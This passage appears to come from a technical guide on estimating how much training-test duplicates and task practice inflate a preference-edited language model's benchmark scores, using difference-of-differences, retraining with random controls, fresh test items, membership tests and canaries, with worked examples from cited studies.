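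After the edit, the model scores 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others, up from a 4-point gap before the edit. The 6-point increase, called the *difference of differences*, is an estimate of how much the duplicates added.

Even with 800 questions, that estimate is shaky. Suppose 20% of the flagged questions went from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, against 16% and 4% of the clean ones. The variance of the change per question is the share of answers that changed minus the square of the net gain. This gives 0.22 − 0.18² = 0.188 for the flagged group and 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186 for the clean group. The standard error of the difference is then

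√(0.188/400 + 0.186/400) = 0.031,

or 3.1 points, so the estimate is barely twice its standard error. Questions that share outcomes make the true uncertainty larger.

The comparison assumes that the two groups would have gained equally without the duplicates. If the flagged questions had started at 90%, they could have gained at most 10 points, and the estimate would have been negative regardless of the duplicates' effect.

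The assumption also fails when duplicates help with clean questions. In the Qwen3-8B experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on clean data raised the score by 5.0 points on the murder mysteries with duplicates and 7.8 points on the others. Training on contaminated data raised the two scores by 18.2 and 17.7 points. The difference of differences for the contaminated model is half a point, so a developer who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the duplicates did almost nothing.

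Contradictory labels allow a sharper test. When the training and evaluation wordings of a pair have opposite majority labels, a model that copies its training answers should become less accurate on those evaluation pairs, even as it improves on others. There may be too few such pairs to measure the effect well.

### Removing the duplicates and retraining

The most direct test is to delete the flagged training items, train again from the same starting model and repeat the evaluation. The score can fall because the leak is gone or because the model had less training data. To tell these causes apart, the developer also trains a version with the same number of randomly chosen items removed.

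Weck and Serra (2023), in *Data Leakage in Cross-Modal Retrieval Training*, did this with SoundDesc, a collection of BBC sound recordings with written descriptions. The model reads a description and has to find the matching recording. Audio-fingerprinting software revealed that 1,388 of the 23,085 training files had a duplicate in the validation or test data. Weck and Serra removed them, and built three more training sets by removing 1,388 files at random. The table shows how often the right recording came first:

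| Training data | All test items | The 648 test items with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 31.3% | 52.2% |
| Random files removed | 29.8–30.2% | 49.7–50.4% |
| Duplicates removed | 26.6% | 21.6% |

Removing 1,388 random files lowered the score by a little over one point, while removing the duplicates lowered it by almost five. The leak itself therefore raised the score by about 3.4 points overall, and by about 28 points on the items with duplicates. If the test set is half of the files outside training, those items make up about 13% of it, which is enough to explain the whole 3.4 points. The duplicates apparently didn't improve the score on the other test items, unlike in the mystery experiment.

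The 648 flagged items were harder than average for the model trained without their duplicates, so comparing the original model's scores on flagged and clean items would have understated how much the duplicates helped.

A preference edit needs a different random control. In Mazeika and colleagues' dataset, each outcome appears in about 55 training questions, so deleting ten flagged outcomes removes roughly 540 questions. Deleting 540 random questions would be a much milder loss, because every outcome would stay in training with about 52 questions. The developer should instead delete ten unflagged outcomes that cover similar topics and appear about as often.

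If the score doesn't fall, the leak may have been harmless, or the detector may have missed most of it.

### New outcomes

A developer who doesn't trust the detector can test the model on evaluation pairs written after preference training and matched to the old ones in topic and difficulty. The model's accuracy before that training and the size of the panel's majority on each pair are both useful measures of difficulty, but the new pairs are unlikely to match the old ones exactly.

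Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for the remaining difference with the help of other models. About 20 reference models take both the original test and a new one, and a curve fitted to their results predicts the original score from the new score. The estimated inflation is

δ = S(original) − H(S(new)),

where S is the suspect model's score on each test and H is the fitted curve. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test. The curve predicts 37% on the original, but the model scored 72%, so δ is 35 points. Resampling both the questions and the reference models shows how uncertain the estimate is.

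#### Why rewording the test is not enough

Dekoninck and colleagues use three kinds of new test: reworded versions of the original questions, new questions of the same type, and a different benchmark for the same skill. Rewording is the easiest, and if the score drops, the model has probably learned particular strings of words. But a steady score doesn't rule out leakage. A model that has learned to prefer the library to the kayak will also prefer longer Sunday opening hours to the gift of a small boat, because it has learned the answer by its meaning, as it would from training on a reworded duplicate.

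To check the method, Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately trained models on half of a benchmark. Of the 61 usable models, 46 were trained on the original questions and 15 on reworded ones. The test with reworded questions detected 89% of the 46. Among the models trained on school mathematics problems, most of those it missed had been trained on reworded questions or on a single pass through the data. The test with new questions of the same type detected 60 of the 61 models.

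Few existing models are suitable references for a preference edit. Models that never trained on a citizen assembly's votes are unlikely to match 90% of them, so the curve would have no points where the developer needs them. Other edits, trained on data known to be clean, could supply some of the missing points. If the unedited model is the only reference, the developer can do little more than compute another difference of differences, with new questions in place of the clean ones.

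The new test should also keep the forced-choice format. Dekoninck and colleagues found an apparent inflation of 39 points for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, when they compared two mathematics benchmarks. They suspect the difference in format caused this, because one benchmark let the model write out its reasoning and the other required a single-token answer.

#### How different the new outcomes should be

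*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents learn from experience in business tasks, describes two opposite mistakes. If the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, an improvement may only show that the agent reused a template. If training and test are unrelated, a lack of improvement is uninformative, because there was nothing to transfer. The benchmark therefore specifies in advance which training tasks support each scored part of a test, and what changes between training and test. If training is meant to change a model's preferences about other people's welfare, a test item with a new outcome about a clinic passes this check, but one about the colour of a bus fails because it is unrelated to the training.

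Testing on a different task can also show whether a trained preference carries over. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to be self-interested, using 400 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Fine-tuning cut the model's cooperation rate from 98% to zero when the other player had cooperated first. In a trust game, where a selfish second player would keep all the money, the fine-tuned model still returned some of it 55% of the time, down from 95%, so the new preference had only partly carried over.

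The model also cooperated whenever it moved first, even when its own stated beliefs made that a losing choice. Lu and colleagues suspect that this habit, which no search for duplicates would have found, came from training data with too many games in which cooperating first was the best move.

### Membership tests

A *membership test* is an attempt to infer from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. It is mainly useful to people who can't see that data.

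Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed one for preference pairs. It compares the trained model with a reference model, such as the version before preference training. For a prompt x with preferred reply y_w and rejected reply y_l, the membership score is

Δρ = P_after(y_w | x) / P_before(y_w | x) − P_after(y_l | x) / P_before(y_l | x).

A high score suggests that the pair was in training. These are the AUCs for telling training pairs from other pairs with Mistral-7B, an open model:

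| Training method | Programming answers | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, which trains directly on the pairs | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| PPO, which trains on a reward model's scores | 0.52 | 0.51 |

On the film reviews, where the preferred reply was simply the more positive one, the test did little better than guessing, even with DPO. Within the first fifth of one pass through the data, the model had learned to tell preferred from rejected reviews more than 90% of the time. It could do this for any review, so the training pairs were hard to tell apart from unseen ones.

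The same problem affects forced choices. If an edit raises the probability of the right letter from 0.3 to 0.9, Δρ is 0.9/0.3 − 0.1/0.7 = 2.86, whether the pair was in training or the model generalized to it. For a training pair that started at 0.8 and rose to 0.95, Δρ is only 0.94. The test would rank a new pair on which the model switched to the right letter above a training pair on which it already favored it.

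Membership tests are also weak on reworded data. Dekoninck and colleagues tried five earlier detectors on their 61 models. Their published percentages imply that four of the detectors caught only four to seven of the 15 models trained on reworded questions, even with thresholds tuned on clean test items. The fifth, which needed no such tuning, caught none. Spiesberger and colleagues also expect these methods to miss semantic duplicates, because most of the methods look for particular strings, but they did not test this.

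Reinforcement learning also makes leaked items harder to detect. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors perform close to random guessing on data from this stage, and that a new method, Self-Critique, improves the AUC by up to 30%. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) explain in *LaRA* that reinforcement learning rewards whole answers, not the probability of each token, so those probabilities are unreliable evidence. They examine the model's internal layers instead and report better detection than with methods that use only its output. Neither result establishes whether such methods can find reworded preference pairs.

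A developer who controls the training data can measure memorization more directly with *canaries*, which are made-up texts planted in the data. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) uses canaries alongside a membership test. For a preference edit, the developer could add 100 pairs of trivial new outcomes to a separate copy of the training data, choose each winner by coin toss, and test the resulting model on reworded versions of the pairs. No general preference predicts a coin toss, so an accuracy clearly above 50% would show that memorized answers carry over to new wordings. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points.

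### Practice with the task itself

Scores can rise even if training and test share no items in any wording. Developers may draw on knowledge of what the test will require when they train a model, for example by adding question-and-answer templates to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this *training on the test task* in their paper *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not consider it cheating, but it makes models hard to compare.

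*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* tested 56 models. Those trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point.

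To find out whether memorized test questions could explain the original gap, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format. In one version, the model chose a letter from a list. In the other, it never saw the list, and its answer was the option whose text it considered most probable. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in points (ARC consists of school science questions):

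| Benchmark | Most probable text | Choice of letter |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 |

Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, unless the leaked copies were also multiple-choice questions. The newer models seem mostly to have been better at choosing answer letters.

A preference edit gives a model a lot of practice with forced-choice questions. Mazeika and colleagues' model answered more than 10,000 of them in training, while the unedited model they compared it with had not been trained on any. Part of the rise from 73.2% to 90.6% could therefore come from the edited model reading the options more carefully or no longer tending to pick "A".

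To separate the effect of practice from that of learned preferences, the developer can train a second copy of the model on the same questions, using as labels the unedited model's own choices, averaged over both orders of the options. This copy gets the same practice without learning the assembly's views. If it scored 76% on the test, practice would account for about 3 of the 17 points. The developer could instead give both models extra practice after the edit, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do with the models they compare, but this would be riskier here because further training could undo some of the edit.
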